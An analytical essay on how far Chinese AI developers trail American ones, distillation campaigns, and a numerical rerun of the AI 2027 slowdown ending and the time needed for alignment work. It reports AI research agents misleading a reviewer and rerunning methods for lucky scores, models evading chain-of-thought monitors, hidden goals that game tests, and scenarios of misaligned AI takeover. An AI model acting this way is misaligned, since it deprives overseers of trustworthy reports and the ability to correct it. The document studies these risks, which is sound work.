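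The four-month gap is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap, and calls the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level the forward-looking gap. Epoch AI also gives the gap as 8 index points, and reports that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months. This is a rough estimate of the forward-looking gap, and it is closer to how long American developers could stop improving their models before someone caught up. It assumes that open-weight developers would keep improving at the average pace of the frontier, which is uncertain if they depend on American models for part of their progress.

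### Release dates and internal models

All these estimates date models by when they became available, so they miss progress that a company keeps to itself. Kokotajlo and Lifland made this point about DeepSeek's R1, which came out on 20 January 2025, a month after OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had already released a preview of o1 and a smaller version, o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Raschka's tracker puts R1 130 days behind, which matches the gap between those early versions and R1. The lag is one month or more than four depending on which OpenAI release counts, and longer still if it starts when OpenAI first had such a model internally.

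ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch AI's seven-month figure because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their most capable models for months, while there is some evidence that Chinese developers rush theirs out. This would put the best systems inside Chinese companies about nine months behind the best inside American ones. The two months are the writer's personal estimate, which outsiders have little means of checking.

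The correction will probably grow if American companies hold models back for longer. Public measurements would then show China catching up even if the internal gap stayed the same.

### How much Chinese developers learn from American models

Some of China's progress comes from distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers commonly use it to make smaller versions of their own models. CNAS (2026), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, distinguishes this from adversarial distillation, in which a company uses the technique to copy the abilities of a rival's model without permission.

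Distillation can save a follower a lot of computing power. American companies now use more than half of their computing power for techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The finished model's answers contain much of what it learned, so another developer can copy the result without repeating the trial and error. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. This shows that distillation works well on a weak model, but not how much a company near the frontier gains from it.

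Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence of unauthorised use. In February 2026 it attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. About 13 million came from MiniMax, which concentrated on agentic coding, where a model carries out long programming tasks by itself. *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, by Wildeford and Bearman, reports that OpenAI and Google published evidence of similar campaigns at around the same time. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. One campaign by Alibaba, aimed at software engineering and other long tasks, involved 151 million exchanges.

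Chinese models also resemble American ones in measurable ways and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence, since a model could learn to identify itself that way from chatbot text on the public internet.

Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China's government has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute, and the number of messages does not show how useful they were. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert calls the effect of the campaigns that Anthropic described in February "very mixed". He notes that most distillation is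 fairly harmless, such as using a model to clean up data that a developer already has, but he thinks that data in the right area can greatly speed up a developer that is behind.

People also disagree about how good a distilled model can be. A White House memorandum in April claimed that such models look comparable on selected benchmarks but never match the original's full performance. The programmer Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cyber abilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. Kimi K3's results in July fit the memorandum better, since the model did very well in Arena's votes but much worse at attacking networks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as a possible reason, but a model with less training on cyber tasks would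 show the same pattern.

The best-known estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese developers comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. According to ChinaTalk, the institute reasons that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. The institute estimates that distillation shortens this lead by 6.5 months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation.

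These estimates rest on little direct evidence, mainly a few experiments such as DeepSeek's with R1. Original Chinese research could also explain part of the 6.5 months. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, though many work in the United States. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies find better algorithms faster, because American companies have more chips to test ideas on. It suspects that the total benefit of following is more than 6.5 months, since a follower can also wait for training data to get cheaper, read about proven methods and steal secrets.

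### What happens when the leader stops releasing models

If Chinese developers erase half of the expected lead by learning from American models, they might slow down when new ones stop appearing. The Hindustan Times compares them to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but cannot overtake it. In ChinaTalk's example, following the United States is worth six months of progress to China, and American companies start to hold back each new model for an extra six months. Chinese developers then have six months' less material to learn from, so the gap between the best systems in each country may hardly change, although the gap between public models would shrink.

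Unlike a water-skier, a company that is behind can overtake the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes three ways for a company with little compute to compete: inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods and training on the leader's outputs. Only inventing better methods could give it the lead, but copying gets it close enough for one good invention to put it ahead. A follower that is seven months behind when releases stop can also go on learning from the latest public models until it gets near their level, so the effect of a pause may take months to appear.

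American companies started a partial test of this in the second half of 2026. They moved to close a loophole, found in August, that had let Chinese companies see their models' reasoning, and they began looking more aggressively for large-scale copying. Anthropic says its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says that testers who try to recover its models' hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. But Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around its measures, and some Chinese resellers already sell their customers' conversations with Claude as training data. Hiding the reasoning also protects coding skills less, because customers still see which files the model edits and which tests it runs.

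Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared about two months after Fable 5.1 despite these measures. This is weak evidence about whether the measures work, since Moonshot could have collected its training data before they took full effect. Models that Chinese developers train entirely in 2027 will be better evidence.

For a slowdown, it is more useful to know how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, as *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues. The paper divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, which includes distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the help that American models give to Chinese researchers. The derived part might stop growing during an American pause, while the homegrown part would keep growing.

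This helps OpenBrain less than one might expect, because OpenBrain has not released Agent-4. DeepCent therefore cannot be learning from Agent-4's outputs, and loses nothing when it is switched off. Dependence on the leader slows a follower only while the follower can still buy access to the leader's work or steal it, and DeepCent has mostly lost the ability to do either before the vote.

### The 2026 lag and the scenario's two months

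AI 2027 has DeepCent about six months behind in mid-2026, which is close to the gap the government institutes measured for GLM-5.2 that summer. In the story, the gap is two months at the vote, over a year later, after China has stolen Agent-2 and AIs have taken over most of the research. Raschka's 64 days are a poor reason to think that the real gap is already that small, because they are based on public models' scores on an old index, whereas OpenBrain's two-month lead is between the companies' best internal systems. The closest real equivalent for 2026 is ChinaTalk's figure of roughly nine months.

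A lag of seven or nine months may shrink once AIs speed up research. AI 2027 expects a multiplier of 10 to make overall progress five times as fast. At that speed, the best models on Epoch AI's index would gain 70 points a year instead of 14. If the best Chinese models stayed 8 points behind, the lag would fall from about seven months to six weeks. The gap in capability would be the same, but an American developer that stopped would have far less time before China caught up.

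Measuring the lag in months would be just as misleading if only the American companies sped up. Chinese developers, still gaining 14 points a year, would need seven months to reach the level the Americans had when the acceleration began. The lag would be seven months at both the start and the end of that period, but the gap in capability would have grown from 8 points to 40.

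## The ending rerun with a larger lead, a lead of weeks, and none

If OpenBrain slowed down as it does in the story, it would need a lead of about one month to build a superintelligence before DeepCent. Without the compute merger and the American sabotage, it would need about four months. These figures come from a simple calculation based on the scenario's numbers, not from the scenario itself, and different assumptions would change them by months. With a smaller lead, DeepCent would finish first. DeepCent fails to align its AI in the story, so the likely result would be a misaligned superintelligence that neither country controls.

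### How long DeepCent needs to catch up

A follower reaches the leader's present level after this much time:

catch-up time = progress the leader made during the lag ÷ the follower's speed

At the start of October 2027, OpenBrain has a two-month lead over DeepCent. Its multipliers were 25 in August and 50 in September, so it made 25 + 50 = 75 months of ordinary algorithmic progress in those two months. DeepCent's AI is about as good as OpenBrain's was at the start of August, so its multiplier should also be about 25. At that speed, DeepCent needs 75 ÷ 25 = 3 months to catch up. If its multiplier rises as OpenBrain's did, it needs only two months, the same as OpenBrain's lead.

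A six-month lead, from April to September, amounts to about 115 months of ordinary progress, using estimated multipliers for the months in between. That is only 50% more than August and September alone, because OpenBrain's research was slower earlier in the year. But a rival six months behind would also be much slower. With a multiplier of about 5, it would need almost two years to catch up at a constant speed, or six months if it accelerated like OpenBrain. A two-week lead amounts to about 25 months of ordinary progress, which a rival with a multiplier of 50 would make in two weeks.

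DeepCent could be slower than this because it has half of OpenBrain's compute. Each company's multiplier is relative to its own unaided researchers, so two companies with the same multiplier can move at different speeds. The AI Futures Project puts DeepCent at half of OpenBrain's pace in August, mainly for lack of compute. But DeepCent is two months behind in both August and October, so it must have made as much progress between those months as OpenBrain made between June and August, which is full speed. The calculation below uses three quarters speed as a compromise.

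### What it costs to go back to a readable model

Switching from Agent-4 to Safer-1 sets OpenBrain back by more than its whole lead. Safer-1's multiplier of 20 returns the company to about its mid-July level, a loss of about 83 months of ordinary progress, and the two-month lead was worth only 75. OpenBrain also spends October building Safer-1 while DeepCent keeps going. The total delay is about three and a half months, so OpenBrain would need a lead that long to avoid falling behind a rival that moved as fast as OpenBrain had.

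The multiplier may overstate OpenBrain's loss, because it only measures how much an AI speeds up research. OpenBrain still has its data, its staff and whatever it learned from Agent-4. By this measure DeepCent is already ahead in November, while in the story the gap is only narrowing.

### Four leads at the October vote

The calculation places both companies on OpenBrain's original schedule, which gives the dates when OpenBrain would reach each level of capability if it never slowed down. On this schedule, as in the race ending, OpenBrain has Agent-4 with a multiplier of 70 at the start of October and superintelligence in mid-December. If DeepCent is two months behind at the vote, it is therefore at the schedule's 1 August level. On 1 November, the switch to Safer-1 puts OpenBrain back at the schedule's mid-July level.

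From then on, OpenBrain covers one month of the schedule per calendar month if it gets the other companies' compute. This matches the story, in which OpenBrain regains Agent-4's level in January and reaches superintelligence in April. DeepCent covers three quarters of a month per calendar month. Sabotage slows it by 25% in December and January and by 40% from February.

Without the merger, OpenBrain would have 20% of the world's compute instead of 50%. If DeepCent loses a quarter of its speed by having half the compute, the same relationship implies that OpenBrain would lose about a third of its speed, which would delay its superintelligence from early April to mid-June.

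On the original schedule, superintelligence arrives two and a half months after the vote, so a DeepCent that starts two months behind has to make four and a half months of progress. It makes 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 months of progress by the start of December and another 2 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 1.1 by the start of February. At 0.45 months of progress per calendar month, the remaining 1.9 take just over four calendar months, so DeepCent reaches superintelligence in early June.

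These dates are close to the story's. In the calculation, OpenBrain overtakes DeepCent in early February, and DeepCent-2 is superhuman at everything by the June summit, as it is in the story. The main difference is that the calculation puts DeepCent about three weeks ahead in mid-December, when the two are level in the story. The similarity does not make the story more likely to come true, since the calculation uses the story's own numbers.

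The table applies the same method to the other leads. It gives the December and April gaps in months on the original schedule, rounded to the nearest half month.

| Lead at the vote | Merger and sabotage | Ahead in mid-December 2027 | Ahead in mid-April 2028 | First to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | Both | OpenBrain, by 3 | OpenBrain, by 5 | OpenBrain, by 11 months |
| Six months | Neither | OpenBrain, by 2.5 | OpenBrain, by 2.5 | OpenBrain, by 3 months |
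| Two months | Both | DeepCent, by 1 | OpenBrain, by 1 | OpenBrain, by 2 months |
| Two months | Neither | DeepCent, by 1.5 | DeepCent, by 1.5 | DeepCent, by 2.5 months |
| Two weeks | Both | DeepCent, by 2.5 | About level | DeepCent, by 5 weeks |
| Two weeks | Neither | DeepCent, by 3 | DeepCent, by 3 | DeepCent, by 4.5 months |
| None | Both | DeepCent, by 3 | DeepCent, by 1 | DeepCent, by 2 months |
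| None | Neither | DeepCent, by 3.5 | DeepCent, by 3.5 | DeepCent, by 5 months |

With a six-month lead, OpenBrain stays ahead throughout, even using only its own chips, and could give its alignment team the extra time that some members beg for in April. With the merger and the sabotage, it could hold Safer-4 back for most of a year before DeepCent finished. But a lead this large could also provoke a war. In August 2027 American defence officials wonder whether being six months ahead in AI might be enough to leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". Chinese officials could wonder the same, and in December they consider going to war over a gap that has just closed.

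With a two-month lead, OpenBrain needs both the merger and the sabotage to finish first. If it gets only the merger, both companies reach superintelligence at the start of April. If it gets only the sabotage, DeepCent finishes in early June, about ten days before OpenBrain. The published ending uses both, and OpenBrain finishes two months ahead.

If OpenBrain leads by two weeks, DeepCent has a superintelligence by late February even in OpenBrain's best case. The table shows the companies about level in April because OpenBrain keeps catching up in the calculation, but a superintelligence with a five-week head start could probably prevent that. If OpenBrain has no lead, DeepCent finishes in late January, or around 10 January without sabotage.

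The minimum lead is therefore about one month with both forms of help, two with either one and four with neither.

### How the assumptions change the result

DeepCent's speed matters most when OpenBrain has help from the merger and the sabotage. With that help, OpenBrain would finish about two weeks ahead even from a level start if DeepCent moved at half speed. If DeepCent moved at full speed, OpenBrain would need a lead of just over two months, slightly more than it has in the story. Without the merger or the sabotage, OpenBrain needs a lead of between three and a half and a little over four months at either speed. The range is narrow because, if compute matters a lot, DeepCent is slow, but so is OpenBrain when it has only its own chips.

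When OpenBrain is delayed, the minimum lead it needs grows by less than the delay, because DeepCent is slower. Each extra month of safety work adds about half a month to the minimum lead with sabotage and three quarters of a month without. If the merger took effect in February instead of November, for instance because the other companies went to court, OpenBrain would finish a month later and need a lead of about a month and a half.

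The two cases with small leads are probably too favorable to OpenBrain. They assume the same sabotage as in the story, where the sabotage depends on America's growing advantage in capability. If DeepCent were two or three months ahead in December, it would more likely be the better attacker.

The time it takes to get from Agent-4 to superintelligence could reverse the result in either direction. In the race ending, OpenBrain takes about two and a half months. The AI Futures Project's supplement on takeoff speeds gives April 2028 as the median date for superintelligence without a slowdown, four months later than in the race ending, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to after 2100. It estimates that human researchers working without AI would need 19 years (interval 2.3 to 380) to get from an AI that matches the best of them to one that is vastly better, and then another 95 years (interval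 2.4 to a million) to reach superintelligence.

More compute is a good substitute for a lead only if there is enough time to use it. If a model at Agent-4's level could become a superintelligence almost immediately, a two-month lead would not be enough, because DeepCent would reach that level in late December, almost three weeks before OpenBrain. If the step from there to superintelligence took until April 2028 on the original schedule, OpenBrain would finish first even with no lead, as long as it kept the merged compute and the sabotage continued. It would overtake DeepCent in late May.

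If progress were slower throughout, OpenBrain would also lose more time by stepping back. Its multiplier rises from 20 to 70 in about two and a half months. If that took five times as long, which the AI Futures Project considers plausible, returning to a multiplier of 20 would set OpenBrain back about a year. A two-month lead would then be far too short, although a rival with the same gap in capability would also be more months behind.

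The writers have lowered some of their estimates of how much AI speeds up research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the forecast for full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because its estimated speed-ups before that point are smaller. The team has since moved its dates earlier again, but the revision shows how uncertain the multipliers are, and every result in the table uses them.

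### If the first superintelligence is DeepCent's

If America lost the race in AI 2027, the result would more likely be a defeat for both governments than the Chinese victory people usually describe. DeepCent's hurried attempt at alignment fails, and its AI ends up regarding the Chinese population as "an annoying impediment". Kokotajlo and Lifland describe alignment as a young field without established practices, in which one can find an expert to call almost anything safe.

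In the published ending, the misaligned Chinese superintelligence faces Safer-4, which is aligned and has more power behind it. The two make a deal, and people keep the Earth. If OpenBrain and DeepCent were level at the vote, the Chinese superintelligence would exist by late January, when OpenBrain's best model would be Safer-2. Safer-2 is aligned but only about as capable as Agent-4, so it would have little to bargain with. The stronger Safer-3 would follow in February, but OpenBrain would not have a superintelligence until April.

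OpenBrain could not avoid this by racing, because if it kept using Agent-4, it would have a misaligned superintelligence in mid-December. With no lead, slowing down would postpone the first misaligned superintelligence by about four to six weeks, unless DeepCent slowed down too or people used those weeks to reach an agreement. With a six-month lead, slowing down gives people an aligned superintelligence first.

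The scenario assumes that DeepCent fails to align its AI, just as it assumes that OpenBrain succeeds. If DeepCent's method worked, or if its AI happened to be obedient, the Chinese government would control the first superintelligence, and the usual fear of a Chinese victory would be justified. A misaligned AI might also treat people better than the one in the race ending does. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it quite plausible that even Agent-4 would care about people's well-being to some extent. But nobody at OpenBrain or in the White House could count on either possibility, and they would know only that a less careful developer was going to finish first.

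### If DeepCent relies on OpenBrain's work

In the reruns, DeepCent's speed does not change when OpenBrain stops. Suppose instead that a third of that speed came from OpenBrain's published models, stolen ideas and stolen weights, and that this help ended at the vote. DeepCent would then cover half a month of the schedule per month instead of three quarters. Without the merger or the sabotage, OpenBrain would need a lead of less than two months instead of about four. With both, OpenBrain would finish slightly ahead from a level start, though a rival that is already level could hardly be getting a third of its speed from OpenBrain.

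This would make a two-month lead sufficient without emergency measures, but it does not fit the story well, since DeepCent has already lost its last spy. OpenBrain's best public model, released in July, is Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3. DeepCent's own AI is probably better than that by October. In the calculation, DeepCent is also ahead from early November to early February, so OpenBrain would have more to gain from copying during those three months.

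Dependence would matter more if OpenBrain slowed down earlier, say in spring 2027, when DeepCent was still working with the stolen Agent-2. It would also matter more if DeepCent were six months behind, because it could then learn a lot from Agent-3-mini and from the spies' reports. The real Chinese developers of 2026 are closer to that position, since their models are several months behind and American models are sold to the public.

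A theft during the slowdown might make the outcome safer. If China copied Safer-2 in January, along with the method OpenBrain used to train it, DeepCent would have the working alignment technique it lacks in the story. China would also get a model as good as Agent-4, but in the two-month case it already has a model about that good by then.

### If DeepCent also stops

By January, DeepCent has the same reason to slow down that OpenBrain had, but in the story it continues. In the two-month case, its AI is by then almost exactly as capable as Agent-4 was at the October vote.

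If both companies are level in October and both go back to a readable model, DeepCent has to do the same safety work with a tenth of the world's compute. By the rule used above, it would move at about half the speed of a merged OpenBrain and reach superintelligence in late August 2028. OpenBrain would get there in early April, or in mid-June without the merger, so it would finish first even if the Americans gave up all sabotage.

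If both companies slow down in the same way, a lead hardly matters and the company with more compute comes out ahead. This is good for the United States, but it also explains why China might refuse. DeepCent would be giving up an even race for one it expects to lose, so it would probably want a limit on American compute or a share of the results in return.

If the companies were level in October and DeepCent only began to worry in January, as in the story, it would have about three weeks left before superintelligence. Its leaders would have to give up a model that was about to win them the race, on evidence that might be no stronger than the memo about Agent-4. With a two-month lag, they would have several months to change their minds.

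### Critics of the ending

The MIRI post criticizes the premise in the most detail. Max Harms, who wrote it, expects a much closer race. He does not think any American company will have a clear lead in August 2027, and he would not be surprised if China were level or ahead by then. China would have pooled its companies' work for around six months, while American companies still competed with each other. It would have fewer chips but better algorithms. Harms also expects ideas to keep spreading as researchers change jobs, publish results and talk at parties, which makes it hard for any developer to stay months ahead.

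If he is right, the real situation would resemble the bottom half of the table, where the ending fails even with the merger and the sabotage. He also thinks reports of a Chinese lead might push the White House to force American companies to work together in October, roughly when OpenBrain needs the merger. But he expects this to take time and employees' loyalty to their companies to be a major obstacle.

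His forecast of parity is fairly tentative. He describes what he would expect in the world he considers most plausible, and says he is uncertain how secret the Chinese effort will be. The gaps that American and British government testers measured in 2026 fit his view that a follower can stay within months of the leader with far fewer chips, but they do not show China level with the United States.

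A member of the AI 2027 team said in an online discussion that the race between American companies had turned out closer than he had realised, which counts against putting a single company so far ahead. He still thought it was reasonable to guess that one of them would regain a lead of a couple of months within a few years. But he was talking about OpenBrain's American rivals, so his answer does not settle whether China could be level with OpenBrain.

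Another critic argues that America could not slow down without losing its lead because China's compute might grow faster. He assumes that Chinese compute grows fivefold a year, while American compute grows about 3.4-fold (by half every four months). He admits that this assumption is flawed. Even if it held, the faster growth would make little difference during the slowdown, because a fivefold American advantage would shrink to about fourfold in six months and would take four years to disappear. China's faster growth would matter more if the safety work took years, or if a war over Taiwan cut off America's supply of new chips.

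*OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, a late 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, doubts that OpenBrain could build a strong enough model with readable reasoning. The post uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes half the time. It estimates that training by trial and error can make a model's horizon at most 20 times longer. An AI that codes better than any person would need a horizon of about 800 hours, so the underlying model would need one of 40 hours before this training. GPT-4.5, one of the largest models at the time, had a horizon of about half an hour.

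The post's central estimate is that a model with a 40-hour horizon would require about 5,000 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). All Facebook posts together might contain 140 trillion. The post concludes that the first superhuman coders will probably not reason in ordinary language. In that case, OpenBrain would have to invent another readable design before it could build Safer-1.

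The evidence for this has weakened. The post cited signs of a slowdown in 2025, when METR measured a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, seven times as long. The post's estimate of the computing power needed also has a very wide margin of error, and the lower end is within the range the post describes as practical. Still, the post identifies a serious weakness in the ending. If Safer-1 could not improve beyond a multiplier of 20, DeepCent would overtake it by the end of March 2028, even after starting six months behind and being constantly sabotaged.

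The AI Futures Project invited readers to write alternative scenarios that branched off wherever they thought the story first went wrong, and planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best ones. The team has also written more scenarios of its own. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presented the team's newer work as an attempt to describe an AI transition that people could be proud of.

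## How long the safety work would take

The reruns all assume that OpenBrain has an aligned AI as capable as Agent-4 about three months after the vote. If this took 15 months instead, OpenBrain would need a lead of at least six months, or over a year without the compute merger and the sabotage. Nobody has attempted anything like OpenBrain's task. In 2026 AI agents found ways to reduce ten well-known safety problems within a day or two each, mostly in small models. But OpenBrain has to replace an AI that hides its goals, and researchers disagree about whether that would take months, take years, or never succeed.

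### How human judgement slows the work

In the story, AIs speed up safety research about as much as they speed up everything else. OpenBrain's research speed multiplier rises from 20 in November to about 70 in January, an average of roughly 40. Three months at that speed yield 3 × 40 = 120 months of ordinary research, or ten years.

But the multiplier describes research that makes AIs more capable, and Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AIs to be worse at alignment research. Agent-3's training includes a lot of capability research and hardly any alignment research. Alignment research is also harder to train for. In the race ending, OpenBrain's ten or so alignment researchers have many copies of Agent-3 that can quickly code any experiment. People still have to judge the results, because they cannot trust Agent-3 to tell a good solution from one that only looks good.

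At these speeds, even a little human work makes a large difference. If people do a fraction h of the work at their normal pace and AIs do the rest 40 times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ 40)

With h at 10%, research goes only about eight times faster, so ten years of research takes 15 months. The table shows the lead OpenBrain would need in each case, calculated as in the reruns.

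| Share of work at human speed | Overall speed-up | Time for ten years of ordinary research | Lead needed with merger and sabotage | Lead needed with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 times | 3 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 1% | 29 times | 4 months | 1.5 months | 5 months |
| 10% | 8 times | 15 months | 6 months | 13 months |
| 25% | 4 times | 32 months | 14 months | 26 months |

The ten-year figure comes only from the story's numbers, and the real job could be much bigger or smaller. A larger team would shorten the human part, since people can check different results at the same time. But some judgements, such as whether to trust Safer-2, have to wait until the other work is finished.

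By the same calculation, a two-month lead covers about five months of safety work with the merger and the sabotage, and less than three without them. An eight-month lead, the size CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro, covers about 18 months with them and eight without.

### Greenblatt's plans

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorted strategies against misaligned AI by how much political will and lead time they require. The AI Futures Project's newer scenario, AI 2040, uses the same labels. The blogger thezvi summarises them in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*: in Plan A, the US and China agree to slow down; in Plan B, the leader sabotages rival projects to gain time; in Plan C, it uses up the lead it already has; and in Plan D, it races to superintelligence. AI 2027's slowdown ending is roughly Plan C.

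These plans allow very different amounts of time. In AI 2040, Plan A delays superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who have worked out Plan C in more detail, assume a lead of one to twelve months and a company willing to slow down for several of those months. In their plan, the company pauses once its AIs can automate both AI research and safety research.

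A company that pauses earlier gets less help from its AIs. Greenblatt and Larsen do not expect much benefit from pausing later either, because researchers would have to hold smarter AIs back until people understood the results, which is the same bottleneck as in the table. A company with a large lead could still pause earlier and have time left for a second pause at the more useful level.

Greenblatt and Larsen would also save part of the lead for after the pause, so that the AIs that take over the research can proceed carefully. OpenBrain has only a few weeks of its lead left when it builds Safer-4. They think that even if a company followed their advice, the most likely result of Plan C would arguably still be a takeover by misaligned AIs.

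Under Plan D, the company's leaders may not slow down at all, and safety depends on a few worried employees. *Ten people on the inside* argues that about ten such employees could substantially reduce the risk if they were thoughtful and had even a minimal budget. They could not do what OpenBrain does after the vote, however long the company's lead was.

The post *What's the short timeline plan?* imagines a company in almost exactly OpenBrain's position. The company expects to build AGI, an AI with broadly human-level abilities, by 2027 and will accept a delay of three months at most. The author offers some suggestions but does not think they are "anywhere near sufficient". Redwood Research's plan for a fictional responsible developer gives more than four months as an example of a long coordinated pause. By that standard, OpenBrain's three months are fairly generous for a company acting alone,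 but we can't tell from this comparison whether they are enough.

### What automated researchers did in 2026

The best evidence for fast safety work comes from an experiment published in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents a model with a known fault and had them look for a training method that would fix it. They studied ten faults:

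- sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's mistaken belief
- giving in to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to help with harmful requests
- obeying instructions hidden in documents or other data
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
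- concealing uncertainty

For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote up a method and trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip. It then posted the score for the other agents to see and build on. The agents could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model. Most of the models they trained were small, with two to seven billion parameters (learned numbers).

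The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

gap closed = (score − starting score) ÷ (perfect score − starting score)

A method that raises a score from 40 to 70 out of 100 therefore closes half of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests per fault by taking their geometric mean, which is zero if a method fails to improve the score on even one test. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. In all ten cases, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

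These fixes made the models worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The check for lost abilities was too coarse to reject such methods.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. Each researcher had at least a year's experience and a published paper on one of the ten faults, and could spend up to eight hours on the task. The agents beat the best human idea for every fault, after 6.4 hours on average. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for lost abilities. The comparison favours the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. Starting new agents from a human idea did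 not improve their results, which suggests that people may not be needed to choose the direction of this kind of work.

Another test was closer to OpenBrain's situation. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Its best solution used only about 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. However, the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the kind of audit that produced the score. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvement would survive further training on difficult tasks, which is the kind of training that makes OpenBrain's models misaligned.

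An earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), looked at how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. People will face a similar problem once AIs are smarter than they are. Anthropic says its agents outperformed human researchers in this experiment too.

### Why hidden goals are harder to fix

Chen and colleagues could measure every fault they wanted to fix. An AI that hides its goals can work out what a test rewards and behave accordingly, which makes such measurements unreliable. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that a model might follow its developer's principles only temporarily, only as a means to something else, or only in situations that resemble its training. If a new training method raises the model's score, the developer does not know whether the model has become safer or just better at passing the test.

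Greenblatt and Larsen suggest studying substitutes. Researchers could try to catch a model that is scheming, produce one on purpose, or train a model to act as a schemer might. They could also study a looser analogy, such as a model that expresses conservative political views only when confident the user is conservative. A fix that works on the substitute might not work on the real thing. Greenblatt and Larsen think that building good tests could be most of the difficulty, and the agents cannot try methods until those tests exist.

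Each attempt may also take longer. Chen and colleagues warn that some faults may appear only when an AI works on something for days. 150 attempts at half an hour each take 75 hours of training. If each took three days, all 150 would take 450 days one after another, or 90 days five at a time. Faster AIs and more chips would shorten this, but OpenBrain could easily spend its three months on one round of experiments like those Chen and colleagues finished in two days.

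OpenBrain also cannot trust its AI researchers, since Safer-1 does much of the safety work and is misaligned. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of these cases an agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. But these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and Anthropic notes that their attempts to cheat still tended to show up in their written reasoning.

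### Whether an AI's reasoning stays readable

OpenBrain gets around these problems by reading Safer-1's reasoning. But according to The Stack, OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model's chain of thought compared with earlier models.

OpenAI found that models like Astra could evade its monitors, mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. It found no evidence that they hide reasoning inside unrelated text, and thinks the problem may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. Astra was also less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety and security restrictions. These results suggest that a company could be less sure of noticing if Astra were hiding goals of its own, though they do not show that it is.

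OpenAI says keeping this kind of monitoring possible is a core goal of its research. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called readable reasoning valuable but "fragile".

Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times before writing anything. Fortune (2026) reports that this alarmed several safety experts, who feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further until nobody could read their models' reasoning at all. They did not necessarily think the design had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

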